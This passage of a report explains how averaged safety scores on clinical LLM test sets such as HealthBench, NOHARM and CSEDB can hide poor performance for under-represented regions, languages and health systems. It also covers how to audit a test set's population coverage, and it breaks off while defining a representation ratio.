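# Population coverage of clinical test sets and the regional failures that language-model safety scores can hide

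## How an average safety score can hide a regional failure

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now answer medical questions from patients and doctors. To measure how safely they do this, researchers give a model a test set (also called a benchmark), which is a fixed collection of clinical cases with a method for scoring the answers. They average the results over all the cases to get an aggregate safety score, which people use to compare models.

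Every case describes a patient who speaks some language and depends on some health system. People who want to use the model usually have a wider target population in mind, meaning all the patients, languages and health systems for which the score should hold. A stratum is one part of that population, such as Hausa-speaking patients of primary clinics in northern Nigeria. If few or none of the cases come from a stratum, a model can give patients there dangerous advice with little or no effect on the average score. In this report, a hidden regional failure is unsafe performance in one region that the aggregate safety score does not reveal.

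*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) compares health AI test sets to drug trials, whose results hold only for the sort of people who enrolled. Its audit of six health test sets found gaps, including in demographic representation.

### Three tests and how they arrive at a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, consists of 5,000 conversations about health between a model and a patient or a professional. *Medmarks* (2026), a paper that gathers many medical tests into one suite, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries and 26 specialties listed the types of situation the test should contain. A language model wrote most of the conversations from those lists, and the physicians then wrote a separate rubric for each conversation. A rubric is a list of criteria that add or subtract points. A second language model, called the model grader, judges whether an answer meets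 each criterion.

Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, who rewrote part of the test for Japan, set out the scoring rule:

case score = points for all criteria met ÷ all the positive points on offer

Suppose a rubric gives 10 points for sending the patient to an emergency department, 5 for asking about current medicines and 5 for plain language, and deducts 8 for recommending a drug that could do harm. An answer that sends the patient to hospital in plain language, but also recommends the drug, earns 10 + 5 − 8 = 7 points out of 20, or 0.35. Without the drug it would have earned 0.75. The model's overall score is the mean of its case scores, cut off at 0 and 1. Because the criteria cover accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication and instruction following, a HealthBench score of 0.48 is a general mark for quality, with deductions for dangerous mistakes, and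 does not mean that 48% of the answers were safe.

NOHARM (Numerous Options Harm Assessment for Risk in Medicine) measures potential harm more directly. Its cases come from electronic consultations at Stanford Health Care in California, in which a primary care doctor writes to a specialist with a question about a patient and receives written advice. The developers narrowed 4,356 consultations from 2023 and 2024 to 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties. They changed details such as exact ages and laboratory values to protect patients' identities. They also made ten variants of each case, with changes that should not affect the right advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

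For each case, three physicians rated possible actions from 1 to 9 (4,249 actions across the test). A model commits a harm of omission if it leaves out an action rated 7 or higher, and a harm of commission if it recommends one rated 3 or lower. Ratings nearer the ends of the scale mean more severe harm, but an error counts as severe only when all three physicians agree that it is. The main score combines the share of the model's recommendations that were appropriate with the share of appropriate actions that it recommended. Both shares weight mild, moderate and severe errors by 1, 8 and 24. The developers then average the scores across cases, giving each case the same weight.

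The 2026 version of NOHARM covers 20 language models and four clinical tools that search medical sources before answering. A doctor who simply followed the advice from the worst system would have risked severe harm in 24.6% of cases. Omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors. The developers also scored doing nothing, which carried more potential harm than any of the language models.

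The third test, the Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB), comes from China. *A novel evaluation benchmark for medical LLMs* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes how 32 specialist physicians developed and revised its 2,069 open-ended questions, which span 26 hospital departments. Each question belongs to one of 30 metrics, 17 for safety and 13 for effectiveness. Some metrics are pass or fail, such as whether the model overlooks a severe allergy. Others give partial credit. For example, if three rules are worth 5, 4 and 3 points and an answer satisfies only the first, it scores 5/12, or about 0.42.

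Each metric also has a risk weight, from 5 for an immediate threat to life down to 1 for reversible harm. Wang and colleagues, in the preprint of the same paper, give the total as

total score = Σ (risk weight × case score) ÷ Σ (risk weights)

so that a question about a lethal drug interaction counts five times as much as one with the lowest weight. Six models of mid-2025 averaged 54.7% on safety. The best of them, at 91.2%, was MedGPT, a product of Medlinker, the Beijing company that employs the paper's first author. As a ranking of models these results are out of date, but the design is still a good example of an average in which some cases deliberately count for more.

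The three tests differ a good deal in geography. All of NOHARM's cases come from a single American health system. NOHARM assigned specialists from different institutions to review the cases, to limit the influence of any one hospital's habits, but the reviewers still mostly followed the practices of academic medical centers. CSEDB deals with Chinese clinical questions. HealthBench has by far the widest authorship, with physicians from 60 countries, but that count doesn't show how evenly the conversations are spread across those countries. An even spread would give each country about 83 conversations.

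### The score as a weighted mean

All three tests end in an average over cases, and it is possible to rewrite any such average as an average over groups. Sort the cases by region. Let w_g be the share of the cases that come from region g, and s_g the score on those cases alone. Then

S = Σ w_g × s_g

where the sum runs over all the regions. This is only bookkeeping, since adding up the case scores region by region gives the same total as adding them in any other order. Two small adjustments make it fit the tests above. For CSEDB, w_g has to be the region's share of the total risk weight, so a region with mostly low-risk questions would count for less than its number of cases suggests. For HealthBench, the formula gives the mean before the cut-off at 0 and 1.

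Each region's share of the test set depends on which hospital opened its records and which physicians agreed to write cases, so it need not match the region's share of the patients who will use the model.

Take an invented test set of 1,000 cases, with 950 from region A and 50 from region B. The model's answers are safe in 97% of the cases from A and 60% of those from B. The aggregate safety score is

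S = 0.95 × 97% + 0.05 × 60% = 95.15%

That looks like a good model. But suppose that 40% of the patients in the target population live in B. Reweighting, which means recomputing the average so that each stratum counts by its share of the target population, gives

S = 0.60 × 97% + 0.40 × 60% = 82.2%

Going by the published score, about one answer in 21 is unsafe. The rate is closer to one in six for the patients the model will serve, and two in five for those in B.

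Even if every answer in B were unsafe, S would still be 92.15%. Weighting by number of cases also creates a bad incentive for anyone trying to improve the model. Because A has 19 times as many cases as B, one extra percentage point of safety in A adds as much to S as 19 extra points in B. If S were weighted by patients instead, a point in A would add only as much as 1.5 points in B.

Removing the 50 cases from B reduces w_B to zero, so A makes up the whole test set, and raises the score to 97%. The test set is now less informative, but neither the model nor anything in B has changed.

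Reweighting does not solve the whole problem, because the result is still an average. The 82.2% figure correctly describes how often a patient picked at random from the whole population would get safe advice, but it overstates the rate in B by 22 points. A health ministry in B therefore needs s_B itself. Reporting results separately for each stratum is called disaggregated evaluation.

Researchers in medical imaging also found this problem well before 2025. Programs that read scans accurately on pooled data were less accurate for some hospitals and some groups of patients.

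### No cases, too few cases, and cases that disappear into the average

A hidden regional failure can arise in three ways, which call for very different remedies.

If a test set has no cases from a region, that region's score s_g drops out of the formula, and a model that is safe there can get the same overall score as one that is dangerous there. A hospital in Nairobi has this problem if it has only a NOHARM or CSEDB result, as does a hospital in Beijing with only a NOHARM result. The missing cases are not evidence that the model fails in the region, but recalculating the existing results cannot show whether it does. That requires writing or collecting new cases, or finding another kind of evidence.

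A region may have some cases, but too few to support a conclusion. If B had supplied five cases instead of 50, a model that is safe in 60% of B's cases in the long run would still be safe in all five about 8% of the time (0.6⁵), and the report would then show 100% for B. Coverage is how far a test set contains enough cases from each stratum to support a conclusion about it, so having too few cases is a coverage gap, as is having none.

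The number of cases needed depends on the conclusion being drawn. If B has 50 cases and scores 60%, 20 of its answers are unsafe, whereas a region as safe as A would be expected to have one or two. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference that large, so 50 cases are enough to show that B is worse off, but too few to tell whether its true rate is 60% or 65%.

Counting cases can also mislead when many of them are near-copies. NOHARM has 1,100 tasks, or 110 for each specialty, but they are versions of 100 original cases, and a model that does poorly on one version tends to do poorly on the others. NOHARM reports a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 within each family of 11 versions, and therefore calculates its margins of error from the original cases. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 110 tasks in a specialty carry about as much information as 12 to 18 unrelated ones. Similarly,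 a test-builder who takes five cases from a region and generates 20 variants of each has 100 tasks but still learns little about the region.

Finally, a test may include enough cases from a region to show the failure, but only the overall average is published. HealthBench gives a real example of how much an average can hide, although the example concerns subject matter rather than places. *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark* (Hisada, Endo and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the original English-language results of OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-4.1 for each of the test's seven themes.

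| Theme | Conversations | Share of test | GPT-4.1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency referrals | 482 | 9.6% | 0.661 |
| Expertise-tailored communication | 919 | 18.4% | 0.575 |
| Responding under uncertainty | 1,070 | 21.4% | 0.493 |
| Response depth | 360 | 7.2% | 0.473 |
| Health data tasks | 477 | 9.5% | 0.398 |
| Global health | 1,098 | 22.0% | 0.398 |
| Context seeking | 594 | 11.9% | 0.377 |
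| All conversations | 5,000 | 100% | 0.479 |

The average of the seven theme scores, weighted by each theme's share, is 0.479, which matches the overall score. A reader cannot tell from that figure that the model scored 0.661 on emergency referrals but 0.398 on global health, where a good answer depends on local conditions and resources. The average hides this low score even though global health is the largest theme.

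Part of the difference between two themes may come from the questions rather than the model, because each conversation has its own rubric and some rubrics are harder to satisfy than others. The same is true of differences between regions. Still, this is the easiest of the three situations to fix, since it takes only a second calculation on existing results. Wang and colleagues split the CSEDB results by risk level and found that the six models scored 13.3% lower on high-risk questions than on ordinary ones. They also broke the results down by department and by 11 patient groups, including newborns, pregnant women and people with chronic kidney disease. Results can be broken down by region in the same way if someone has recorded each case's region.

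## Choosing the patient groups, languages and health systems to cover

To find the regions missing from a test set, evaluators need a list of the regions it should cover. The first step is therefore to write down which patients the score should apply to. This description needs more detail than "patients in Nigeria". It could specify children under five with a fever, whose parents speak Hausa, Yoruba, English or Nigerian Pidgin and bring them to public primary clinics in Kano and Lagos, where a nurse types the question and follows the national treatment guidelines.

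It is best to write this description before looking at any test set. Someone who has already seen the cases may define the target population as whatever the cases cover, and the test set will then have no coverage gaps by definition.

### How region changes the right answer

The description needs this much detail because the right answer can change while the symptoms stay the same.

The choice of patient groups can start with the likely cause of a fever, which can differ between city and countryside. Pond (2013), in *Malaria indicator surveys demonstrate a markedly lower prevalence of malaria*, compared large African cities with rural areas, using household surveys from about 2009 to 2012. Among young children with a recent fever, 60.1% in rural Mali tested positive for malaria on a rapid blood test, compared with 7.0% in Bamako, the capital, where the sample was only 50 children. In Angola,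 the figures were 24.4% in the countryside and 1.1% in two large cities. Malaria is a sensible first guess in a Malian village, but a model that defaults to it in Bamako may miss the real cause of the fever.

The difference persists after a test. Suppose a test detects 95% of infections and wrongly flags 5% of uninfected children. If 60% of feverish children have malaria, a positive result is correct about 97% of the time, and a child who tests negative still has a 7% chance of being infected. If only 7% have malaria, a positive result is correct 59% of the time, and a child who tests negative has less than a 0.5% chance of being infected. The village nurse therefore has more reason than the city nurse to doubt a negative result and less reason to doubt a positive one. The season matters too. *The Diagnosis of Dengue in Patients Presenting With Acute Febrile Illness* describes a prediction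 program for Vietnam whose "no dengue" predictions were generally most reliable when dengue was rarest.

Guidelines also differ between countries. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 46-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and a 4.5% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. US guidelines recommend a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, for people of her age with diabetes, whatever their calculated risk. British guidance would not routinely offer her one, because her risk is below its 10% threshold. If answers were scored against either country's guidelines, the correct answer for the other would lose marks. Hisada and colleagues found that parts of HealthBench similarly conflict with Japan's guidelines, health system or cultural norms.

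Even the right guideline may require something a clinic doesn't have. Itoh, Lucchi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Using sentinel surveillance system data to characterize severe malaria illness* that larger facilities in Kenya look for malaria parasites under a microscope, while clinics without a laboratory or trained staff use rapid tests. For severe malaria, the national guideline recommends injections of artesunate followed by tablets, with quinine by drip if artesunate is unavailable. A model that recommends only artesunate gives correct advice that a clinic without it cannot follow. Likewise, telling a family to go to the emergency department immediately helps only if they can reach one.

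Finally, the model has to understand the question. *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* (2026) reports large differences in medical performance among 20 languages, with particular problems in low-resource languages, which have little training text. How formal or colloquial the wording is can also matter within one language. A doctor writing a test case might call a child "febrile", while a mother would write in Pidgin that the child's "body dey hot". A test made only of doctors' prose gives little evidence of how well the model understands the mother.

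Translating the words does not account for other local differences. *Perspectives on Cross-Lingual Consistency in LLMs for Medical Questions* (2026) reviews research that draws attention to families who make medical decisions together and material limits on the care they can get.

### Whether models follow local guidelines

Two studies from 2026 suggest that models often do not adapt to each country's guidelines without help, which gives test-builders more reason to worry about this source of error.

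Bazerbachi, Bentegeac and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 short cases about brain and spine imaging for *Cultural bias in large language models' ability to follow neuroradiology guidelines*. In each case, an American medical society and one from France, Britain, Canada or Europe as a whole gave conflicting advice, for example about which scan to use or when. They gave the cases to three models from early 2025: OpenAI's o3 (United States), Mistral Large (France) and DeepSeek R1 (China). Two neuroradiologists, one still in training, judged the answers.

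When the question named no guideline, each model chose the American option in 27 of the 30 cases. When the same questions were asked in French, the count fell only slightly, to between 24 and 26. This alone does not prove that the models were wrong, since they had no guideline to follow and an English question could well come from the United States. A second set of questions, which specified the guideline to use, provides stronger evidence.

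| Model | American guideline named | Other guideline named | Other guideline, with web search | Other guideline, with its text attached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76.7% | 36.7% | 80.0% | 90.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 86.7% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 86.7% |
| Mistral Large | 80.0% | 30.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |

All three models, including the French one, were far worse at following the non-American guidelines. Attaching the guideline text removed most of the difference, which suggests that the models could apply these guidelines fairly well but had trouble recalling them. Each percentage comes from just 30 cases. The researchers chose those cases because the guidelines disagree on them, so the failure rate would presumably be lower on a random sample of scans.

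The choice of scan also affects the rest of a patient's care. For a suspected stroke, American hospitals usually begin with a CT scan to rule out bleeding quickly, whereas French practice emphasizes early MRI. A model that recommends starting with CT at a hospital in Lille may disrupt a service organized around MRI.

The second study, *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. The researchers collected 3,418 guidelines from nine countries and regions and two international bodies, including the World Health Organization. They extracted 32,155 recommendations and had a language model write a conversation around each one. In one task, the tested model read a conversation in which a clinician applied the recommendation, and had to identify the recommendation and name the guideline. In the other,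 the conversation stopped just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the model had to write the next reply. A model grader then checked whether that reply agreed with the recommendation.

The eight models, released between April 2024 and August 2025, identified 71% to 90% of the recommendations but named the right guideline for only 4% to 30%. Their replies followed the recommendation in 22% to 63% of cases. OpenAI's GPT-5 followed recommendations most often, although several other models recognized more of them. A model can therefore do well on questions about what a guideline contains and still not use it with a patient. Not every missed recommendation is dangerous, since a reasonable reply might discuss something else first.

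Most of the models were better at naming guidelines from the United States, Britain and the World Health Organization than those from other sources. But the study itself took 88% of its recommendations from five countries (Canada, Britain, Germany, the United States and Australia) and none from countries in Africa, South Asia or Latin America.

Newer models still have the problem, though it may be smaller. Bergamaschi and colleagues, most of them at Google, built 731 pairs of cases from the American and international editions of a medical reference work, *BMJ Best Practice*. They told seven recent Gemini models which region each patient was in. The models' answers matched the reference advice 11.1 percentage points more often on the American versions. Giving the models the right edition to read reduced the gap to 5.4 points, and giving them the wrong one made their answers worse than giving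 them neither.

Some answers mentioned the British health service or its emergency number, 999, but still applied American criteria. A reviewer who checks only whether an answer sounds local would miss this. Bergamaschi and colleagues used Gemini models to write, answer and grade the cases. They acknowledge that both editions mainly reflect rich countries' health systems.

### Why a country or a language is not a health system

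One stratum per country is too coarse, as the figures for Mali and Angola suggest. Nigeria is a more recent example. According to the National Malaria Elimination Programme's *Nigeria Malaria Indicator Survey (NMIS) Key Indicators 2025* (2026), 35.1% of young children nationally had a positive rapid test for malaria, but the figure was 1.5% in Lagos State and 63.9% in Zamfara, in the northwest. (The survey tested children whether or not they had a fever, so these are not the chances that a given fever is malaria.) If doctors in Lagos wrote all the Nigerian cases, the results could reveal little about Zamfara even though the table would have an entry for Nigeria.

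Grouping patients by language instead can combine people who depend on different hospitals and guidelines, such as French speakers in Lille, Dakar and Montreal. Models may also infer a patient's location from the language. Wong (2026), in *Implicit Geographic Inference in LLM Medical Triage*, described a patient with two weeks of headache, worsening vision and morning nausea to Gemini 3.5 Flash in six languages. The model recommended the emergency room in 30% of runs in English and Arabic but never in Hindi or Japanese, although it rated the case about equally severe in all six. Adding that the patient was in the United States raised the rate by 47 to 77 percentage points in the five non-English languages. Adding to the English prompt that the patient was in Tokyo lowered the rate from 30% to 7%.

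Wong concludes that the model was guessing the country from the language and applying that country's habits. That probably explains part of the result, but language seems to have had its own effect, because the rate still ranged from 40% in English to 97% in Chinese when every version placed the patient in the United States. The experiment covers only one model and one set of symptoms, with 30 runs per condition, but it is still a good reason to record language and location separately, so that Hindi speakers in San Francisco and Hindi speakers in Mumbai are placed in different strata.

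One shortcut is to take an existing case and change only the country. Munira and Kabir (2026), in *Does Country Matter?*, tried this with kidney disease records from Bangladesh and two small open models, Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B. They kept 156 people whom both models had classified correctly, 65 of them with the disease, and then replaced Bangladesh with each of 25 other countries. With some country names, Qwen3 detected only 50 of the 65. Mistral's results changed less. Because both models had classified every case correctly at the start, their accuracy could only stay the same or fall.

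The countries that produced similar results did not have similar rates of kidney disease or similar health systems. Larger models may make better use of a country's name, as Gemini apparently did with Tokyo. But changing the place name in an existing case does not add the local diseases, medicines or referral routes, so counting the result as a local case overstates coverage.

### How much each group should count

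Once the strata are chosen, someone has to decide how much each should count in an overall score. The main options are to weight each stratum by its share of the population, of the disease burden or of the model's actual users.

Population is the easiest weighting to defend in public, because it counts every person equally and the figures usually come from a census. It also provides a systematic way to choose languages. The 20 languages in *Toward Global Large Language Models in Medicine* represent about 87% of the world's people, which leaves out roughly a billion. But population weights don't account for who is ill, so a large, healthy city counts for more than a smaller district where children often have malaria.

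Weighting by disease burden corrects for this, and would suit a tool for one disease or a ministry that mainly aims to prevent deaths. But the weights then depend on how the burden is measured. By rapid test, a young child in Zamfara is about 43 times as likely to have malaria as one in Lagos. By microscopy, the figures are 29.0% and 2.6%, a ratio of only 11. The ratios may differ partly because a rapid test can stay positive for days after treatment has cleared the parasites. Poor records can also make a burden look small. In the same National Malaria Elimination Programme survey, only 18.1% of young children with a recent fever had had blood taken for testing, so clinic records would probably miss many infections.

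The third choice, actual users, gives the best estimate of how safe the model's answers are today, which a company needs to monitor its own product. It is a bad guide to expansion because it leaves out everyone who cannot yet use the system, for example because they have no phone or it doesn't support their language. It also leaves out people who tried the model, got poor answers and gave up. In the invented example of regions A and B, suppose nobody in B has access yet. B's share of users is then zero and the score goes back up to 97%, at a time when a health ministry in B might be using that score to decide whether to allow the model.

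It makes sense to match the weights to the decision. Weights for monitoring a running service should reflect its current users, and weights for deciding whether to extend it should reflect the people it would reach. Where the choice is disputed, publishing the score under two sets of weights takes little extra work and shows whether the dispute matters. A low weight is never a reason to skip testing a group, because a failure there would barely change the average.

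### Cutting down the list

Each characteristic added to a test plan multiplies the number of combinations to cover. A plan with 10 languages, 4 levels of care and 5 patient groups has 10 × 4 × 5 = 200 combinations, or cells, and separating urban from rural areas doubles that to 400. If HealthBench's 5,000 conversations were spread evenly across the 200 cells, each would get 25. NOHARM's 100 original cases would leave at least half of the 200 cells empty.

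Some cells can go at once because hardly any patients fall into them. Others can be merged, provided that the same answer would be right in both and the model is likely to understand the patients equally well. Two neighboring districts with the same language, guidelines, medicines and malaria rates don't need separate tests. After that, planners can rank the remaining cells by expected harm:

expected harm = consultations × share of answers that are unsafe × share of unsafe answers that nobody catches × severity

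Suppose that adults with a cough at teaching hospitals account for 100,000 consultations a year. If 2% of the model's answers are unsafe and doctors miss a tenth of those, 200 unsafe answers go uncaught. Newborns at rural health posts account for 5,000 consultations, but if 10% of the answers are unsafe and 80% of those are missed because nobody more senior is there to check, 400 go uncaught. The test set should therefore cover the newborns first, even though they account for a twentieth as many consultations. The greater danger to a newborn from each unsafe answer strengthens the case.

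Planners have to guess the share of unsafe answers, because that is what the test is meant to measure. Where they have no evidence, they should guess high. Otherwise, groups that nobody has studied will look safe and drop off the list. Tan and colleagues used a simpler filter based on severity alone. They had a language model select the recommendations where a mistake or delay could cause death or severe harm within hours to days, which reduced the set from 32,155 to 6,632. All eight models followed these recommendations less often than the full set, by 1 to 5 percentage points.

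If the list is still too long, planners can test only some of the combinations. In the 200-cell plan, they can choose 50 cells that still pair every language with every level of care and every patient group, and every level of care with every patient group. This selection could miss a failure that occurs only in one three-way combination, such as Hausa-speaking mothers of newborns at rural health posts. Planners should therefore test cells with high expected harm even if they are not among the 50.

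## Auditing a test set and computing its coverage

Once planners have a list of strata, they can check an existing test set by counting the cases in each one. This is difficult because developers rarely publish each patient's age, place of residence or type of clinic. An auditor has to work these details out from the text and label every case before counting.

### Query profiling

*The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, by Rajkomar and colleagues at Apple, describes a way to do this for thousands of cases at once, which the researchers call query profiling. They started with 20,034 queries from six public test sets. HealthSearchQA and MashQA contain short questions like those people type into a search engine, MedRedQA contains longer posts from online medical forums, and HealthBench contains conversations. The other two contain prompts about sleep and fitness, built around wearable-device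 data. The researchers removed 1,327 queries that appeared to come from health professionals, leaving 18,707 from consumers.

They then defined 16 fields to fill in for each query. Some describe the person and setting, including age group, language and region. Others record the medical topic, what the person wants to know and how urgent the problem seems. Suppose a parent writes, "My 3-year-old has had a fever since we got back from Ghana." The age group is under five, the language is English and the parent wants help with a symptom. The region is harder to fill in, because the family has been to Ghana but apparently lives somewhere else.

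OpenAI's GPT-5.2 filled in the fields for four of the test sets, using written definitions, fixed lists of permitted values and rules for doubtful cases. The prompts based on wearable devices all follow the same format, so the researchers labeled those with a simple keyword program. The program mislabeled medical conditions, marking all 1,750 fitness prompts as cases of obesity and breathing disease and all 1,521 sleep prompts as cases of insomnia. The researchers caught the error and discarded those labels.

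The researchers checked GPT-5.2's labels in two ways. First, they had a model from another company, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, label 4,967 of the HealthBench conversations using the same instructions. The two models agreed on 90% of the labels. Because raters can often agree by chance when nearly every query gets the same label, the researchers also calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two raters agree only as often as chance predicts and 1 if they always agree. Kappa averaged 0.77, which is good, but it varied by field. On whether a query needed clarification, the models agreed 92.8% of the time, but kappa was only 0.17.

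Second, two physicians reviewed the labels on 80 HealthBench queries, half of them chosen because the models had disagreed. They judged about 97% of GPT-5.2's labels reasonable. But all 80 queries were in English, and the physicians looked only at the labels for risk, topic and the person's aim. Nobody with medical training checked the labels for age, language or region. The evidence for those labels is that two models following the same instructions usually gave the same answer, but both could have made the same mistake.

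The table gives the main results for all six test sets together, alongside the figures for HealthBench.

| Label | All six test sets (18,707 queries) | HealthBench only (3,692 queries) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 96.4% | 81.5% |
| Aged 65 or over | 861 (4.6%) | 70 (1.9%) |
| Children | 1,190 (6.4%) | 373 (10.1%) |
| Malaria | 39 (0.2%) | 29 (0.8%) |
| Tuberculosis | 25 (0.1%) | 14 (0.4%) |

All the non-English queries come from HealthBench. Malaria and tuberculosis together kill more than 1.8 million people a year, yet the six test sets mention them less often than COVID-19, which appears in 365 queries. In the United States, people aged 65 and over visit doctors' offices more than three times as often as those aged 18 to 44.

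The figure for older adults overstates how well the test sets cover them. Of the 861 queries, 659 come from the sleep and fitness sets, which contain three or five prompts for each case study. Those 659 queries cover only 189 case studies, none of which tests whether a model can manage an 80-year-old's medicines. In the other four test sets, older adults account for 1.3% of queries.

The full label for the remaining 89%, however, is "adult (age unspecified)". It is the default for queries that give no age, so not all of them concern working-age adults. In HealthSearchQA, where the typical question is seven words long, almost every question gets this label. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, counted only stated ages and found them in just 1,030 of HealthBench's 5,000 conversations. Of those 1,030, 36% concern children and 14% concern people over 65.

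So the typical query in these test sets doesn't describe a particular patient. This is still a coverage gap, because a test can't show whether a model adjusts a dose for a small child if no question mentions one. But fixing it might only require adding ages to existing cases and revising their rubrics, whereas a test set that contained only 40-year-olds would need new cases.

Rajkomar and colleagues claim only that the test sets provide too little evidence to tell whether models do worse with older patients or with malaria. They did not run any models on the queries.

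### Audits of more test sets

Six test sets are a small sample, and three later or larger reviews suggest that the pattern is general.

The broadest audit, *InclusionMed* (2026), collected 388 medical test sets released between May 2023 and September 2026. Language models helped summarize each one, and the research team checked the summaries. The first-listed institution was American for 37% of the test sets and Chinese for 32%. English appears in 341 test sets, Chinese in 69 and Spanish, which has several hundred million speakers, in 15.

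The project also combines a few of the test sets into an index for ranking models. It sorts test sets into a grid of nine cells, formed by three kinds of user (patients and the public, health professionals, and administrators) and three kinds of ability (knowledge, reasoning, and carrying out tasks). After screening the 388 candidates and rerunning eight, the team kept four and added one of its own. These five fill only three of the nine cells, and the row for patients and the public is empty.

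HealthBench, whose queries come mostly from consumers, was among the eight. The team dropped it because the scores of eight models were too close together, with a standard deviation of 4 points or less. This rule is sensible for an index meant to rank models but poor for finding hidden regional failures, because models can share a weakness. In the neuroradiology study by Bazerbachi and colleagues, each of the three models chose the American guideline in 27 of 30 cases, so their standard deviation was zero and this rule would have excluded the test.

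The five test sets contain 1,034 tasks. The team could identify a country for only 338, of which 318 were American and the other 20 came from 12 other places. Seventy tasks are in eight languages other than English, with more in Estonian (21) than in Spanish (12). Only 27 of the 2,331 rubric items and checkpoints assess whether an answer suits the patient's context and the resources available.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 56 medical test sets from 2018 to mid-2025 against a checklist of 46 criteria. A language model proposed the scores, and three researchers checked and corrected them. The paper concludes that 37 of the 56 were insufficiently diverse or representative. English appears in 45 of the test sets and Chinese in 17, while Arabic, Russian, Portuguese, Japanese and Hindi each appear in roughly two to six.

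This review relied on papers, websites and other public documents, so a varied test set with poor documentation could get a low mark. Its chart of how many test sets deal with each disease category omits conditions that begin around the time of birth, because no test set covered them. A reader who looks only at the chart sees short bars for neglected diseases but no bar for newborn conditions. An audit should start from the full list of strata and report the count for each, including zeros.

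Unlike these two reviews, *Mind the Gap* (Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues, 2025) starts from the diseases of a particular region. It assesses how well medical test sets represent the burden of disease in Africa. The researchers had built the highest-scoring set themselves.

The same group decided what a good test set should contain, built one to match and then did the comparison, so a high score was close to guaranteed. The result could still be correct, since people who set out to write questions about African diseases should end up with more of them than people who collect American exam questions. Other researchers can check part of it by recounting the questions on malaria or tuberculosis in each set, but judging which questions are clinically relevant would require reviewers with no stake in any of the sets. *InclusionMed* has a milder form of the same problem, because one of the five tests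 in its index is its own and is private.

### What the labels miss

For regional coverage, the most important label is the patient's location, and it is also the one most often missing. Rajkomar and colleagues included a field for region but did not publish how many queries came from each one. Their agreement figures give a rough idea. Kappa is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

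For region, the two models agreed on 96.9% of the HealthBench conversations, with a kappa of 0.77. Together, these figures imply a chance agreement of about 86.5%, which is possible only if both models gave the same label to about 93% of the conversations (√0.865 ≈ 0.93). That label is almost certainly "no region given". If so, only about one conversation in 14 contains enough information to identify the patient's region.

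When some tasks don't mention a country, an auditor can report a range. In the *InclusionMed* index, 318 of 1,034 tasks are known to be American and 20 are known to come from elsewhere. The American share therefore lies between 31%, if none of the 696 unlabeled tasks is American, and 98%, if they all are. The auditor should not report 94% (318 of the 338 labeled tasks) as the American share of the whole index, because that would be right only if the tasks that mention a country were typical of those that don't.

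Records of where the cases came from can narrow the range. Of the tasks in the index, 75 concern healthcare administration in the United States, and another 312 are adapted from the published case records of Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. These 387 tasks with an American source are at least 69 more than a count based on the labels. An auditor who read the descriptions of the test sets as well as the individual tasks could raise the lower limit from 31% to 37%.

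A query's topic can also be a poor guide to its region. Malaria queries don't necessarily come from Africa, even though many of the people who catch the disease live there. In HealthBench, 81 of the consumer queries concern infections related to travel. Some of its 29 malaria queries may well come from tourists preparing for a safari, who need different advice from a mother in Zamfara.

The authors' nationality is another poor substitute, because a doctor in Nairobi can write a rubric for a patient in Chicago. HealthBench's physicians come from 60 countries, but Liu and Liu found that 85% of its conversations are in English. Another 192 are in Spanish and 173 are in Portuguese. The other 387 are spread across 29 languages, an average of about 13 each.

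Besides *Mind the Gap*, Mutisya and colleagues wrote a critique of HealthBench, which *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) summarizes. They fault HealthBench for neglecting tropical diseases and making Western clinical assumptions, despite its international authorship. They did not test any models, so the critique concerns the content of the cases rather than how safely a model answers them.

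Having authors from many countries probably helps, since some of them will write about the patients they know, but a few prolific contributors can distort the totals. Zahra, Sk. and Chung (2026) found in *Whose Facts Count?* that one contributor's interest in the founding dates of places in Colombia produced about 117 (2.7%) of the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA, a general-knowledge test from OpenAI. A count by country would make the test's coverage of Latin America look better than it is. A clinical test set could have the same problem if one doctor wrote all the cases from Peru and they were all about altitude sickness. Counting the people, clinics and topics that supplied a region's cases, as well as the cases themselves, would help reveal this.

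Finally, a small rate of labeling errors can greatly distort the measured safety of a small stratum. In the invented test set from earlier in this report, 950 cases come from region A, where 97% of the model's answers are safe, and 50 come from region B, where 60% are safe. Suppose a labeling program mislabels 3% of A's cases as B's. B then appears to have about 79 cases instead of 50. If the answers to the mislabeled cases are as safe as the rest of A's, B's apparent safety rises from 60% to about 73%, which hides about a third of the gap between the two regions.

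The easiest solution is to ask whoever writes or collects a case to record the details at the time. Separate fields for where the patient is, where the author works and which country's guidelines the rubric follows would prevent most of these confusions. Each field needs an "unknown" option so that auditors don't mistake guesses for facts.

### From counts to measures

Once the cases have labels, several formulas can summarize how well a test set covers its target population.

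Chen and colleagues use the simplest kind, a checklist. They take the main disease categories in the World Health Organization's classification and the list of clinical departments issued by China's National Health Commission, and calculate

coverage ratio = (disease categories included + departments included) ÷ (all disease categories + all departments)

The 56 test sets average 21.8% by this formula. The formula is useful for spotting a test set devoted to skin disease that its developers present as a test of general medicine. But it counts a category as included however few cases it has, and it uses no information about the patients. A test set with one case for every disease and department would score 100% even if every case came from a single hospital in Shanghai.

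The remaining measures compare the test set with a target population. For each stratum g, let w_g be its share of the test cases, n_g its number of test cases and p_g its share of the target population. In the invented example, region A has 60% of the patients and region B has 40%. The results depend on whether p_g is a share of people, illness or users, a choice discussed in the previous section.

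**Representation ratio.** This is the share of cases divided by the share of the population:

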